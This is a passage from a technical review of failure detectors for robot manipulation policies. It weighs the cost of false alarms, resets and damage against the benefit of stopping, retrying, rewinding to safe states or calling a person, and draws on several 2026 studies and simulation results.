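The result is not very sensitive to how heavily a reset is weighted. Stopping still came out worse when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a typical successful attempt as anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. By the same formula, this monitor would be worth acting on only if a reset counted as less than about 0.8 of a typical attempt. That is possible if the robot can start over by itself, but unlikely if a person has to put the objects back.

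### Better detectors and weaker policies

Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, stopping on its alarms would be worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate were below about 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5. The potential gain is small because each failed attempt still needs a reset. With no false alarms, such a detector would lower OpenVLA-OFT's cost per completed task only from 0.297 to 0.261 resets.

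Real detectors fell well short of this. The SAFE-style detector had a target false-alarm rate of 5% but raised false alarms in 26.5% of successes on held-out tasks, which added about 0.50 resets per completed task. For π0.5, a score based on disagreement among sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3% but still slightly increased resets per completed task. A plain timer that stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168 added only 0.004.

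Stopping on the SAFE-style detector's alarms was better than never stopping in three of six held-out evaluations of the weakened policies, which failed in 34% and 58% of attempts. The improvement was at most 0.043 resets per completed task. A higher failure rate helps because there are more failures to stop and fewer successes to interrupt. At 34%, there are 0.52 failures for every success, compared with 0.16 in the main example.

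These gains are fragile. In a stricter comparison that allowed for similarities between variants of the same task, none of the 15 combinations of detector and test set clearly reduced losses compared with never stopping. Yet AUROC over full rollouts was favourable for all 15, as was the measure Seligmann and colleagues designed to reward early detection.

Responding to the same alarms with the gentler recovery script instead of a reset reduced the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, though not enough to establish a benefit with the two stronger policies.

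### When a failure breaks something

All of RESCUE's results come from simulation, and every failure was a timeout with no damage or injury, so stopping could only save time. The costs were also assumed rather than measured on a working robot.

The calculation can also include damage. Suppose every failure that runs its course causes damage equivalent to K resets, and stopping prevents that damage in a fraction q of detected failures. The saving per detected failure becomes c (T_f − t_d) + qK. C also rises by pK / (1 − p), because a fresh attempt can fail and cause damage too. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even false-alarm rates are as follows.

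| Damage per failure | Every alarm in time to prevent it | One in four in time | One in ten in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 5 resets | 34.9% | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| 20 resets | 63.5% | 16.1% | 6.6% |

At the monitor's actual rate of 7.25%, stopping is worthwhile once the damage exceeds about 0.6 resets, provided every alarm comes in time. If only one in four alarms comes in time, the damage has to exceed 3.3 resets. If fewer than about 8% come in time, stopping is never worthwhile, however severe the damage, because each false alarm leads to another attempt that may fail.

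The monitor in the example would probably do badly on this count. When the robot dropped an object after the last recoverable moment, the median delay was 34 steps, which suggests a drop at around step 80, but the average alarm came at step 133. The calculation also assumes that stopping is harmless, which isn't true if the robot is carrying something that slides or spills when the arm brakes.

### How much time is left for a repair

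In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) directly measured the deadline for an emergency stop. Their robot carried an object on a flat tray at full speed and failed if the object fell off. For each failure, they replayed the same movement and stopped the arm at different times, halving the search interval each time, until they found the last moment at which stopping kept the object on the tray. They counted any alarm after that moment as false. They did this both in simulation and on a physical arm.

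On the physical arm, Shangguan and colleagues' detector had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.99 under this rule. On average, it raised the alarm when 93% of the time before the deadline had passed. They regard late alarms as good if they come before the deadline, because the robot gets more work done before an intervention. This makes sense for an automatic brake, but such late alarms leave almost no time for a slower response.

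They also tried slowing the arm down as the estimated risk rose. In one example, a movement planned to take 1.2 seconds failed after 0.86 seconds. With the speed adjustment it succeeded in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. A false alarm then delays the arm by a fraction of a second instead of wasting a whole attempt, so many more false alarms are acceptable.

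Replacing a bad plan takes longer than braking. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated mobile robot that executes 50 actions per plan at 10 actions per second. A world model predicts what the robot should observe if its actions are working, and a growing mismatch between predictions and observations triggers an alarm. The policy then takes about 0.3 seconds to rewrite the rest of the plan, while the robot continues with the old actions.

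Liu and colleagues disturbed the robot, for example by pushing an object or offsetting a joint. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the disturbance but early enough for new actions to start while at least one of the tested repairs still worked. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, alarms were timely for 77.9% of the failures, with about 1.3 seconds to spare. The best detector that computed its score only when the policy planned reached 68.6%.

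A timely alarm often didn't prevent failure. Rewriting the plan once rescued 16.9% of the attempts that would have failed, but caused 2.8% of those that would have succeeded to fail. When repeated repairs were allowed, 55.8% of disturbed attempts succeeded if the new plan was available immediately, 47.6% if it took 0.3 seconds, and 31.4% if it took a full second. The one-second repairs did worse than ignoring the alarm and waiting for the next scheduled plan, which succeeded in 34.0% of attempts.

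In undisturbed attempts, the system raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%. Replanning at fixed intervals, tuned to use about as many calls to the policy, reached 64.8%. The alarms therefore helped more than extra replanning alone. These results also come only from simulation, and the policy failed often, which left the system many chances to help.

### Stopping, retrying or calling a person

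The right response to an alarm depends on how disruptive a false alarm would be and how much time remains. Stopping and resetting makes sense when failures cause expensive damage and the alarm comes before the damage occurs. If the worst outcome is a timeout, a time limit may work nearly as well as a detector. Setting the threshold for the usual 5% false-alarm rate can make a detector far too sensitive for a policy that rarely fails.

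Retrying from an earlier position usually takes less effort than a reset. Landeg and Tambe had the arm retrace its recent movements after an alarm, then let the unchanged policy try again. On long simulated tasks, this raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. The gain for π0.5 is uncertain because it shrank to 0.7 points on runs not used to choose the settings. With a more sensitive alarm threshold and longer retreats, π0.5's success rate fell by 1.9 points.

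Where the robot returns after an alarm can matter more than the detector. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to find safe intermediate states in the demonstrations, such as the moment just after a completed grasp. After an alarm, a physical two-armed robot returned to the last of these states it had passed. Average success over six tasks rose from 66.7% to 80.0%, and from 18.3% to 76.7% when a person deliberately disrupted every attempt.

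Replacing their detector with FAIL-Detect lowered that last figure to 67.5%. Keeping their detector but rewinding only until the alarm cleared lowered it to 20.8%, because the robot resumed from the path that had led to the failure. A team with a mediocre detector may therefore gain more by choosing better recovery points than by improving the detector's score. Rewinding can't restore a broken object, though, and Zheng and colleagues assume that nothing blocks the robot's direct return.

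A retry also works better if the robot can do something different the second time. In *LEAF* (2026), AI agents that controlled a robot directly got up to three attempts at each task. They solved 36 of the 57 instances they had failed at first when they had a full record of earlier attempts, compared with 14 when they had no record.

Calling a person suits failures that the robot can't undo, but only if the situation won't get worse during the wait. If the alarm gives only a second or two of warning, the robot should first move to a safe pose or hold still. With the detection and false-alarm rates from the worked example, about one call in three would be unnecessary. If the policy failed in only 2% of attempts, four in five calls would be unnecessary. An unnecessary call wastes less of the person's time when their help is useful anyway, as in Diff-DAgger, where the expert's demonstration becomes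 training data.

Before letting an alarm trigger a response, a team can run the same tasks with and without that response and count the failures it rescues and the successes it disrupts. Vasudev and colleagues suggest a pilot of 50 tasks. In a simulated household benchmark, the agent in their pilot failed 89% of the time, and intervening recovered about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes. At those rates, intervening would raise the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points. The largest statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points. A good robot policy would fail too rarely in 50 attempts to show how many failures the response can rescue, so the team would need to run several hundred attempts or provoke failures on purpose.
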